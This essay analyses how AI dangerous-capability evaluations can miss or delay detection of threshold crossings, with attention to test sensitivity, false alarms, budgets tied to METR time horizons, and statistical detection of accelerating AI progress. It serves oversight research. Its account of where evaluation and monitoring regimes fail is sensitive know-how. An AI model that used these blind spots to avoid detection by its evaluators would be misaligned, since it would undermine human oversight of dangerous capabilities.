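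An evaluator testing for several dangers has to divide the tests among them. Suppose the stronger evaluator in the scenarios splits a sensitivity of 2 equally among four unrelated dangers, each with its own threshold at level 5. Each danger then gets a sensitivity of 0.5 and has an 8% chance of being missed. If the system crosses all four thresholds, the evaluator misses at least one of them 29% of the time. Bova and colleagues list a model with several related estimates as an open problem, because they expect the greatest risks to come from systems that combine dangerous capabilities. If detecting one danger made another more likely, the evaluator could use that link to direct further tests.

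### What if tests raise false alarms?

Bova and colleagues' model excludes false alarms, though they acknowledge that real tests produce them. This assumption matters a great deal because the estimate is a maximum, so a single false detection can determine it, even though the same error would barely change an average of many results.

Suppose tests above the true level wrongly report a danger at a rate of 0.05 per level, a fortieth of the stronger evaluator's sensitivity. The tests at the five levels above the threshold then have a 22% chance of raising a false alarm in one round, even if the system is nowhere near the threshold. Adding more tests of severe dangers would increase that chance. This is an argument against the previous advice, but the original model can't account for it.

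The evaluator could wait for two separate detections above the threshold before raising an alarm. This cuts the chance of a false alarm from 22% to under 3%. For the stronger evaluator under constant sensitivity, the expected delay doubles to about one step and misses remain rare. But for the weaker evaluator, the share of crossings missed rises from 8% to 29%.

A related problem, which the paper lists as a barrier to effective testing, is that developers dismiss early warnings as false positives because a deadline is close. Every such dismissal is a mistake in a model that assumes no false alarms, but if false alarms are possible, some dismissals are justified, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which.

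### Do test results persist?

Bova and colleagues assume that an evaluator learns nothing new by repeating an unchanged test, but they treat the results of newly added tests as independent. They chose this version because it makes the delay and the share missed easier to calculate and interpret. They also describe an alternative in which the evaluator resamples from all tests between the current estimate and the true level.

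The share of crossings missed depends heavily on whether test results persist or are independent on each rerun. If results persist, the weaker evaluator whose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 misses 41% of crossings. If it instead reruns every test once per step and the outcomes are independent each time, the total sensitivity applied above the threshold is 0.5 in the first step, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These add up to 3.5, so the share missed is e⁻³·⁵, or 3%.

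Persistence also means that evaluators may never detect a crossing if progress stalls. Suppose the system stops improving at level 5.5, and sensitivity is constant below that level. The stronger evaluator then misses the crossing 37% of the time and the weaker one 78%, however many more rounds they run with the same tests.

A model that clearly fails a cybersecurity test can later pass it with better tools. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a set of tests. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. So an evaluator should rerun old tests when better tools become available, as well as when a new model does.

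### Steps, scales and parameters

The model measures delay in units of AI progress. Bova and colleagues compare it to survival analysis, but with AI progress in place of time until an event. An evaluator has to know how fast danger is rising to convert levels into months. A delay of 1.55 levels is about nine months if systems gain two levels a year, and under five months if they gain four. Faster progress shortens the delay in months because the system reaches the next test sooner, but the system is just as far past the threshold when evaluators detect the crossing.

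This conversion assumes that a test takes place as soon as the system can pass it. With quarterly rounds, the evaluator also waits an average of a month and a half for the next round. A fast-moving system that gains four levels a year would gain half a level in that time.

The choice of scale also matters. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that questions about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of capability, and that existing measures may only get the order right. The share missed does not depend on how the scale is spaced, because stretching part of it to twice its length halves the sensitivity per level there but leaves the total sensitivity above the threshold unchanged. The bias and any delay expressed in levels do change, so neither means much until someone defines one level.

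Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues say their numbers are purely illustrative and explain why published evaluations don't supply better ones. They examined tests for deceptive behaviour from Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and METR's tests of software and research tasks. Both organisations report how often systems succeed or misbehave on groups of tasks. Converting these percentages into a sensitivity would require more experiments on how well each test is calibrated, and probably a composite measure covering several suites. Bova's later model, which adds costs and budgets, takes its success curves from METR's data.

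An evaluator could roughly estimate the sensitivity by testing systems known to differ by one level and recording how often the suite detects the difference. If the suite detects it with probability p, the sensitivity is −ln(1 − p) per level. If the rise from 30% to 45% in the running example counted as one level and each level got one round, the sensitivity would be 0.6 with 25 tasks and 2.3 with 100, close to the two rates in the scenarios. The comparison is loose because those rounds allow some false alarms and detect a change in success rate, not the crossing of a danger threshold.

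Averaging an uncertain sensitivity is as misleading as averaging detection probabilities. If r has the same value throughout the scale, and that value is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, its average is 1.25. A constant sensitivity of 1.25 would miss 0.2% of crossings, but the true chance of a miss is the average of the two miss probabilities, which is 4%, about twenty times as high. Nearly all of that 4% comes from the possibility that r is 0.5, which would make the tests weak at every level.

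## How does the evaluation budget affect the delay as tasks grow longer?

Halving an evaluation budget can delay the detection of a threshold crossing by about five months or by almost nothing, depending on how the evaluator estimates capability from the results. Bova compared two methods in what appears to be the only published simulation of this question. Fitting a success curve, as METR does, worked well even under large budget cuts, while adding up weighted success rates needed close to a full budget to work well. Bova does not give delays in months, so the five-month figure comes from the hand calculation below.

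### The simulation, step by step

Bova measures a task's difficulty, x, as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a skilled human needs for it, so each additional unit of difficulty doubles the task's length. The simulation has six steps.

1. **Forecast the success curve.** Bova repeated the logistic regressions that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran on METR's data. The time horizons followed an exponential trend, doubling about every seven months, but the slopes varied a good deal between models. He fixed the slope at its average and moved the curve along the trend in three-month steps from 2025 to 2030.
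2. **Forecast the cost of a task.** For each AI model, he regressed the logarithm of the cost of a run on x, allowing for the fact that failed runs tend to be cheaper. On average, the cost doubled with every d units of difficulty, where d is about 1. So a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run: c(x) = 2^(x/d), in units that make c(0) = 1.
3. **Define a full evaluation.** It covers tasks from an easy end b, where the system succeeds 90% of the time, to a hard end u, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With r tasks per unit of difficulty, it contains r(u − b) tasks and costs C = r·d·(2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d)) / ln 2.
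4. **Apply the budget.** An evaluator with a smaller budget R drops the hardest tasks first. The hard end then moves down to d · log₂( R·ln 2/(r·d) + 2^(b/d) ).
5. **Simulate the round.** The program draws tasks evenly from the remaining range and decides each attempt by chance, using the success curve for that date.
6. **Estimate capability and compare it with the threshold.** The share of simulated histories in which the estimate reaches the threshold is the detection probability for that date. The delay is the median wait after the crossing among the histories with a detection.

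The alarm threshold for the logistic estimate is a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds. The alternative is a weighted score, which multiplies the success rate at each level of difficulty by x and adds up the results. Levels that the budget doesn't cover add nothing to the score. Its alarm threshold is about 62.5, the score that a system with a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds would get on a full evaluation. Bova intends this score to represent business as usual, since most evaluators report the percentage of tasks solved and informally judge the tasks' severity.

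Bova plots detection probability against capability for several budgets. With the logistic estimate, the probability rises steeply around the threshold even on a small budget. With the weighted score, the curve moves to the right as the budget shrinks, and the crossing becomes more likely to go undetected for the whole period. The text omits the budget levels, the slope, the number of tasks per level, the number of simulated histories and the spread of the delays, so the plots can't be reproduced exactly from the text alone.

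Bova describes 2²⁰ seconds (291 hours) as roughly two weeks. That is 12 days around the clock, but METR's horizons count working time, and 291 hours is more than seven 40-hour weeks. Kwa and colleagues' trend reaches one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, so it crosses 291 hours around the end of that year. The simulation stops in 2030, which leaves about a year at most for detection. Crossings that take longer to detect count as undetected and drop out of the median.

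### From a budget to a delay

The calculation below follows Bova's steps with two simplifications: tasks come in whole levels, each twice as long as the last, and the success curve has a slope of β = 1. The system has just reached the threshold.

| Level x | Task length (hours) | Success rate | Contribution to the score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 36 | 89% | 15.1 | 1 |
| 18 | 73 | 80% | 14.4 | 2 |
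| 19 | 146 | 67% | 12.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 291 | 50% | 10.0 | 8 |
| 21 | 583 | 33% | 7.0 | 16 |
| 22 | 1,165 | 20% | 4.4 | 32 |
| 23 | 2,330 | 11% | 2.6 | 64 |

The alarm threshold in this version is 66.1, the sum of the contributions before rounding. It differs slightly from Bova's 62.5 because of the simplifications. The costs add up to 127, and the top level accounts for half of that.

An evaluator with half the budget can afford the six lower levels, which cost 63 in total. The score is then 63.6, about 2.6 points short of an alarm. As the system improves, the evaluator lengthens the tasks to match, so the success rates stay the same and only the weights rise. The six success rates add up to 3.39, so each doubling of the horizon adds 3.39 points. Gaining the missing points takes 0.75 doublings, or 5.3 months at seven months per doubling. If the evaluator tests every three months starting on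 the day of the crossing, the average score first reaches the threshold in the round six months after the crossing.

Here are the results for deeper cuts, in months. The last column is the standard error of the fitted horizon with ten tasks per level, converted to months at the same rate of progress.

| Levels kept | Share of full cost | Delay of the score, tasks follow the system | Delay of the score, tasks stay at the threshold | Standard error of the fitted horizon |
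|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 50% | 5.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 24% | 15 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12% | 34 | 14 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 71 | never | 11 |

The fourth column is for an evaluator who keeps using tasks centred on the threshold instead of moving them up. The system's success rates on these tasks rise as it improves, so the score reaches the alarm threshold much sooner. But with only three levels left, even a perfect result adds up to 54 points, which is too few to trigger an alarm.

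Bova's description fits moving tasks better, but the score is very noisy under that design. With ten tasks per level, it typically differs from its average by 7 points, as much as the system gains in two doublings. Bova reports that the weighted score does well near a full budget, so the simulation must have used many more tasks per level or kept the tasks in place.

### Why the fitted curve needs less money

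Under the logistic model, a task that the system solves 89% of the time provides as much information about the system's horizon as one it solves 11% of the time. In the example, the easier task costs one sixty-fourth as much. Dropping the top level therefore saves half the money and loses only 8% of the information. Easy tasks can't replace hard ones under the weighted score, which counts every level the evaluator drops as a failure.

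So the logistic estimate's advantage comes largely from how Bova built the simulation. It draws results from a logistic curve and then fits a logistic curve to them, so results on easy tasks predict results on hard ones. This holds less reliably for real models. Meng and colleagues found some evidence that newer models improve more on hard programming problems than their results on easier ones predict. An evaluator who had dropped the hard problems would miss that extra progress.

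The fit itself can also be wrong. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. If horizons double every seven months, a 20% reduction moves the estimated date of a crossing by more than two months. The mistake affected older models less, so it also distorted the trend.

The success curve could also be exponential, which would happen if an agent's risk of failure were the same in every minute of human work. The logistic curve fits METR's data better, but in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein says he doesn't know how much weight to give this against the simplicity of a constant failure rate. The two curves differ most on the expensive tasks. At nine times the system's horizon, the logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 10% success and a constant failure rate predicts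 0.2%. If the failure rate is constant, the longest tasks in a full evaluation use half the money and the system fails almost all of them.

Bova's alarm rule also favors the logistic estimate because it raises an alarm as soon as the estimate reaches the threshold, without limiting false alarms. A noisier estimate therefore leads to more early alarms as well as more late ones, and the median delay hardly changes. Suppose the evaluator in the example tests every quarter and the crossing falls midway between two rounds. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between rounds, the chance of at least one alarm before the crossing is 35% with a full budget and 58% with four levels.

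To limit the false alarm probability to 5% for a system just short of the threshold, the evaluator must wait until the estimate exceeds the threshold by 1.645 standard errors. Under this stricter rule, a round has an even chance of detecting the crossing if it is held 4.8 months afterward with a full budget, or 9.2 months afterward with four levels. A smaller budget therefore also delays the logistic estimate, but by much less than it delays the weighted score.

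### Which results come from the data?

| Part of the model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the horizon | doubles every seven months | fitted to METR's data |
| Slope of the success curve | average over the models | fitted, then held constant |
| Cost of a run | proportional to task length | fitted to METR's data |
| Full evaluation | from 90% down to 10% success | chosen |
| Budget cuts | hardest tasks go first | assumed |
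| Placement of tasks | centred on the system's true horizon | assumed |
| Threshold | 2²⁰ seconds | chosen |

The slope has a large effect on cost. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. The hardest tasks in a full evaluation are nine times as long as the system's horizon with a slope of 1 and 17 times as long with a slope of 0.77, which nearly doubles the cost of the evaluation.

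The weighted score's delay depends on the assumption that evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. An evaluator with half the budget could keep all seven levels and run five tasks on each. The average score would be the same as with a full budget, so there would be no systematic delay, only more noise. This is worse for the logistic estimate, because thinning out every level raises the standard error from 2.9 months to 4.1, while dropping the hardest level raises it to 3.1. However, dropping the hardest tasks goes against the 2024 advice of Bova and colleagues to divide a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

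The simulated evaluator centres its tasks on the true horizon, which a real evaluator doesn't know. A real evaluator has to build the tasks beforehand from a forecast, which may be too low. If the system is two doublings ahead of the forecast, an evaluator with a full budget loses little precision, because the harder levels are still informative. With only four levels, the system solves most of the tasks, and the standard error triples from 5.6 to about 17 months. Low budgets are therefore riskiest when progress is faster than expected.

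This analysis also assumes that suitable tasks exist. In the example, even the easiest task in a full evaluation at the threshold takes 36 hours, while the longest task in the data Bova used to fit the model takes 30 hours. The results near the threshold, including the cost of a run, are therefore extrapolated.

### When the budget doesn't keep up

Bova typically sets the budget as a fraction of the full cost. Since that cost is proportional to the horizon, the budget must double every seven months to stay a constant fraction. This is 3.3-fold growth every year, or about 380-fold over five years.

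If the budget is a fixed amount of money, the weighted score can miss the crossing entirely. Suppose the evaluator can afford all seven levels seven months before the crossing, when the horizon is half the threshold, and can afford one fewer level each time the horizon doubles after that. The average score is 62.6 at the start, 63.6 at the crossing, 62.4 seven months later and 57.9 seven months after that. It never reaches 66.1, and it falls after the crossing even though the system keeps becoming more capable. A fitted curve would still give an alarm, because the evaluator can still afford tasks longer than the threshold.

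In the running example, too, the evaluator can afford fewer tasks as they grow longer, starting from about 100 a year at their current length. The tasks have to double in length every seven months to keep the system's success rate near 30%, so the same money buys about 30 tasks a year after one year and 9 after two. If the evaluator looks for the rise to 45% with a running total updated after each task and accepts one false alarm every five years, the approximation for such totals gives a delay of under six months at first, nearly a year after one year, and about 20 months after two.

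### Faster growth and dearer runs

Horizons have grown faster than the simulation assumes. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 143 days on models from 2024 alone. The best model in their study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about five hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of 12 hours. If horizons double every 143 days from there, they will reach 2²⁰ seconds in late 2027, about two years earlier than in the simulation.

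The effect of faster growth on the delay depends on the budget. If the budget stays a constant fraction of the full cost, the delay gets shorter in months but not in doublings. With a budget of half the full cost, it falls from 5.3 months to 3.5, but the budget has to grow almost sixfold every year. If the budget is instead a fixed amount of money, the number of tasks in the running example falls from 100 to 17 within a year, and the delay grows to about 15 months, compared with nearly a year under the slower trend. Growth could also slow down again, and Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow it somewhat.

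The effect of more expensive long tasks depends on the budget in a similar way. Suppose each doubling in length triples the cost of a run. The top level then accounts for two thirds of the full evaluation's cost, so an evaluator who can pay a third of that cost loses only the top level. But if the price of the easiest level is unchanged, the full evaluation costs 8.6 times as much as before. A budget that used to cover all seven levels now covers five, and the weighted score's delay rises from zero to 15 months.

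There is some evidence that costs rise faster than task length. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord used a METR chart that relates spending to horizon to estimate what AI models cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from roughly $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for tasks less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

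This doesn't directly contradict Bova's estimate that cost is proportional to length. Ord's figures show the cost of pushing one model to the limit of its ability, whereas Bova's regression covers METR's spending on tasks of all lengths. Ord calls the evidence moderate and suspects the chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models several times over. Correcting this would lower GPT-5's costs at both lengths without changing the ratio between them.

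Ord also found that AI models with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, even at their most economical task length. Bova's model leaves out price differences between AI models because it sets the cost of the shortest task to 1 for each of them. If each new generation costs more to run on the same task, running a constant number of tasks becomes more expensive every year.

Evaluators can also save money by limiting how much an agent may spend on each attempt. In Bova's simulation, a budget cut removes tasks but never stops an attempt early. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate AI agents, especially newer ones. The logistic estimate doesn't correct this. If the limit halves a system's measured horizon, the alarm comes one doubling late, or about seven months on Bova's trend,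 however many tasks the evaluator runs. METR avoids this by letting a model continue until its performance levels off, which, as Ord points out, sometimes takes many times more computing than necessary. AISI has released a tool that keeps running where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

No one else appears to have published a replication or extension of Bova's simulation. Bova suggests three extensions: measuring how far evaluators underestimate a system when they have had little time to study it, using scores that cover several kinds of risk, and using better measures of cost, such as research time, staff budgets and the time available for testing before release.

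### What a long task costs to build, time and run

The cost model covers only the cost of running the AI system. Evaluators also have to write each task, check it and time humans doing it. According to Rein, creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work as of late 2025. He estimated that timing humans on HCAST, the main set of tasks in METR's suite, cost tens of thousands of dollars or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He thought this would get pretty expensive for tasks that last weeks or months, and he was unsure whether METR could keep measuring horizons in the same way.

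METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. Outside the very short tasks, professionals made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%, in which case each usable completion time required more than two attempts on average.

By these figures, a full evaluation at Bova's threshold, with ten tasks on each of the seven levels, would take roughly 46,000 hours of human work for one attempt at every task. That is 18 times the human hours in METR's whole study. At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's wage that Kwa and colleagues use for comparison, the work would cost $6.6 million. Half of that would pay for the ten longest tasks, each of which takes 14 months of full-time work.

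Running the AI system could cost as much as timing the humans. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have been paid for the same task. If each run cost a tenth of the human cost, METR's usual eight runs per task would add about $5.3 million. The evaluator pays for human timing once but for runs with every new model, so the runs become the larger expense over several rounds. This would happen sooner if run costs rise with task length as steeply as Ord's figures for GPT-5 suggest.

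An evaluator can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task takes instead of timing people doing it, but the result depends heavily on whose time the estimate describes. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At seven months per doubling, that difference equals 16 to 29 months of progress, more than the budget-related delays in most of the calculations above. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the staff's times would predict.

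Grading also becomes more expensive because, as Kwa and colleagues note, difficult, realistic tasks often have success criteria too complex for a program to check. A more basic problem is that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration (METR, 2026). An evaluator would have to decide what a seven-week task for a single agent should look like before paying anyone to build it.

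A lower threshold would avoid much of this expense. Rein says METR would become a lot more concerned at a horizon of about 40 hours, because people might then be able to delegate weeks of AI research to AI systems. A full evaluation centred on 40 hours would need about 6,400 hours of human attempts, which would cost $0.9 million at the same wage. On the seven-month trend, AI systems reach a 40-hour horizon 20 months before they reach 2²⁰ seconds.

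## How soon can faster progress be told from noise?

Bova's simulation assumes that AI progress keeps a steady pace, but some of the developers' safety commitments depend on noticing when the pace changes. In another simulation, the detection method picks up a doubling of the pace two to three months after it begins, but it also gives a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories in which the pace never changed. Real accelerations have taken longer to establish. Analysts raised the possibility of a speed-up in 2024 about a year after it probably began, and firmer analyses followed most of a year later.

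### A simulated acceleration

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in late 2025, puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses the logistic model, with a benchmark's average score in place of the success rate on a single task. On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To find out whether a sudden change in that pace would be visible, Ho and colleagues generated artificial histories:

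1. Draw random release dates for, say, 600 models over ten years. Each model's true capability lies on a line that becomes several times steeper on a chosen date, plus a random error with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.05.
2. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the models' original pace and never accelerates.
3. Give each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.
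4. Estimate every model's capability from the remaining scores, without using the true values.
5. Fit a line with one break to the estimates for the frontier models. The program chooses the date of the break as well as the two slopes.
6. Raise an alarm if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

If noise is at its baseline level and every model accelerates, periodic evaluations detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline makes detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection is 27% faster when all models accelerate than when only a quarter do.

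The published code is a better starting point than the paper for reproducing these figures, because the main text and the appendix list different settings. The main text lists accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting 25% or 100% of models, while the appendix lists 2.5 and 5 times, affecting 10% or 100%. The appendix also varies the number of models from 40 to 120 a year, and its formula includes the random error only before the break, which looks like a mistake.

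The alarm threshold matters most. Ho and colleagues use a ratio of 2 on real data but mention only "a certain threshold" for the simulations. If the simulations also used 2, an accurate estimate of a true doubling would fall below the threshold about half the time, however much data the program had. Early alarms would then come from estimates that happened to be too high.

The simulation also assumes a steady supply of scored models. Its 60 models a year, with seven or eight scores each before the discards, resemble the real dataset, which has 179 models and 1,324 scores. But each simulated model gets its scores on the day it appears, and scores are missing at random. In practice, evaluators take time to test a new model, and they often skip benchmarks that are too easy for it.

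### Why noise has such a large effect

A short calculation explains the effect of noise. Suppose the evaluator knows the old trend, and after the break progress runs δ units a year faster. A model that appears t years after the break lies δt above the old trend, plus an error with standard deviation σ. The variance of the least-squares estimate of δ is σ² divided by the sum of the squared times, t². If m models a year appear at even intervals, this sum is about mT³/3 after T years, so

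standard error of δ = σ · √( 3 / (mT³) ).

The first models after the break contribute little because they have hardly left the old trend. For a given level of confidence, the required time T is proportional to

(σ/δ)^(2/3) · m^(−1/3).

Eight times as much noise should therefore make detection take four times as long, close to the factor of 4.1 in the simulation. Four times as many accelerating models should shorten the detection time by 37%, compared with the 27% that Ho and colleagues found.

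The formula does not correctly predict how the size of the change affects the delay. Going from a twofold to a fourfold acceleration triples δ and should halve the delay, but in the simulation the delay barely changed. Ho and colleagues call this surprising. The false alarms may partly explain it. A rule that often fires by chance will sometimes fire soon after a break, and the simulation counts that as a quick detection whatever the size of the change.

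Sixty models a year is the output of a whole industry. For a single developer with six a year, the formula gives a delay 2.2 times as long, or roughly four to six and a half months instead of two to three.

The evaluator in the running example follows only one system. Suppose the system attempts 25 fresh tasks each quarter, always at a difficulty where it succeeds about half the time. Each round then measures its capability in log odds, with a standard error of 0.4. Suppose also that capability grew by 2 log odds a year before the change and grows by 4 a year after it. The table gives the chance that a single test with a 5% false alarm probability detects the change, assuming that it happened midway between two rounds and that the evaluator knows the date.

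| Round after the change | Months after the change | Old trend known exactly | Old trend estimated from four earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4.5 | 63% | under 46% |
| Third | 7.5 | 98% | 46% |
| Fourth | 10.5 | over 99% | 63% |
| Sixth | 16.5 | over 99% | 84% |

Uncertainty about the old slope more than doubles the time needed to detect a change reliably. An evaluator who begins testing only when progress seems to be speeding up has no earlier rounds to compare against.

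### How much an alarm is worth

To measure false positives, Ho and colleagues ran the method on histories without acceleration. It wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

The search for a break date is a likely cause. When a candidate date is near the end of the data, only a few models are left for estimating the later slope. Suppose 15 models a year set a new record, with an error of 0.05 each. Two months after a candidate date, the formula gives the extra slope a standard error of 0.33, so a steady trend of 0.55 a year has about a 5% chance of appearing to double. With an error of 0.10, the chance is about 20%. The program tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best, so random error has many chances to produce an apparent speedup.

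The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that probability was 10% and the method detects 90% of real accelerations (an assumed figure, since Ho and colleagues report detection times but no overall detection rate). Out of 1,000 cases, 100 contain an acceleration, and 90 of those produce an alarm. Of the other 900, 38%, or 342, produce a false alarm. An alarm is therefore correct 90 times out of 432, or 21% of the time.

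| False positive rate | Alarm is right, if the prior probability was 10% | Alarm is right, if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 63% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative. With a 10% prior probability of an acceleration and the average false positive rate, it lowers that probability to under 2%.

Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study. They call it ad hoc and suggest replacing it with sequential methods, which include CUSUM. Alarms from two independent indices would raise the probability from 10% to 38%, but most indices draw on the same models and many of the same benchmarks, so their errors are correlated and a second alarm adds less evidence.

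### The acceleration of 2024

On real scores from 2023 onwards, the method places a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Because that is just under the threshold of 2, the rule raises no alarm for the best-documented acceleration. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to METR's time horizon implies that the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3.

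Other analyses also show an acceleration, but they differ on when it happened and how large it was. Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration in its own capabilities index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method with updated data, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons.

| Analysis | Measure | Date of the break | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | time horizon | 2024 | about 1.75 |
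| Ho and colleagues | combined scale, data from 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues | combined scale, older data included | mid-2024 | about 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | capabilities index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |

Developers may have begun to train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores than on other benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. By late 2025, the faster pace had added about 0.5 units, so such training could explain only part of the gain.

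In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures, rather than relying on a single kind of break. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. In some versions they also interpolated between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

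On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little chance of detecting a break in the trend. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

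### How long did anyone take to notice?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. This was 11 months after the break that Ho and colleagues later fitted. The Rosetta Stone paper followed in late 2025, and METR published revised time horizons in January 2026. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, the revised figures imply tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months.

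These 11 to 21 months are a poor measure of the method's delay. Nobody was running the method in 2024, so it could not have raised an alarm then. The starting date is also uncertain. If the trend in the time horizon changed in October 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility only five months later. The 11 to 21 months also include the time it took to collect data, write the papers and publish them.

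Hindsight also makes the break look easier to detect than it was. Several benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone dataset came out in 2025, so current estimates of 2024 models rest partly on tests that didn't exist at the time. A fair measurement would repeat the fit for every month since early 2024, using only the scores available in that month. Ho and colleagues come closest to this by extrapolating the trend up to September 2024, which slightly underestimated progress over the following year. But they chose that date because it was just before reasoning models appeared, and nobody could have known in September that it was the right one.

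Published doubling times should also come with the period they cover. Globaia, a website that charts AI data, gives a doubling time of 129 days for METR's time horizons since 2023. A line fitted over those years averages the slower growth before the break with the faster growth after it, so it understates the later pace.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The best public models provide only weak evidence of a further break. Globaia reports that the top score on Epoch AI's index reached 174 in November 2026. The index fixes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. The top score has therefore risen by about 19 points a year since then, 1.2 times the baseline of 16 that Anterola and colleagues use. Part of that gain came from a jump in November, and one model is not enough to show whether faster progress has begun.

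Some analysts look for acceleration in revenue instead of test scores. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But the combined growth rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. For example, if one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

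If a developer that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, the capability frontier (the line through the best models) bends upwards at that point, even though neither developer has changed its pace. A break in the frontier is therefore ambiguous unless analysts also fit a separate trend to each developer's models.

A one-time jump in one developer's models can also look like a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

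### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to those scores. A small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

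The public evidence for faster progress comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Globaia reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on the redacted evidence as well, METR judges overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

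The result depends on which models and benchmarks go into the fit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says the 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up, but may be too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. Without other developers' models, METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR includes newer internal models.

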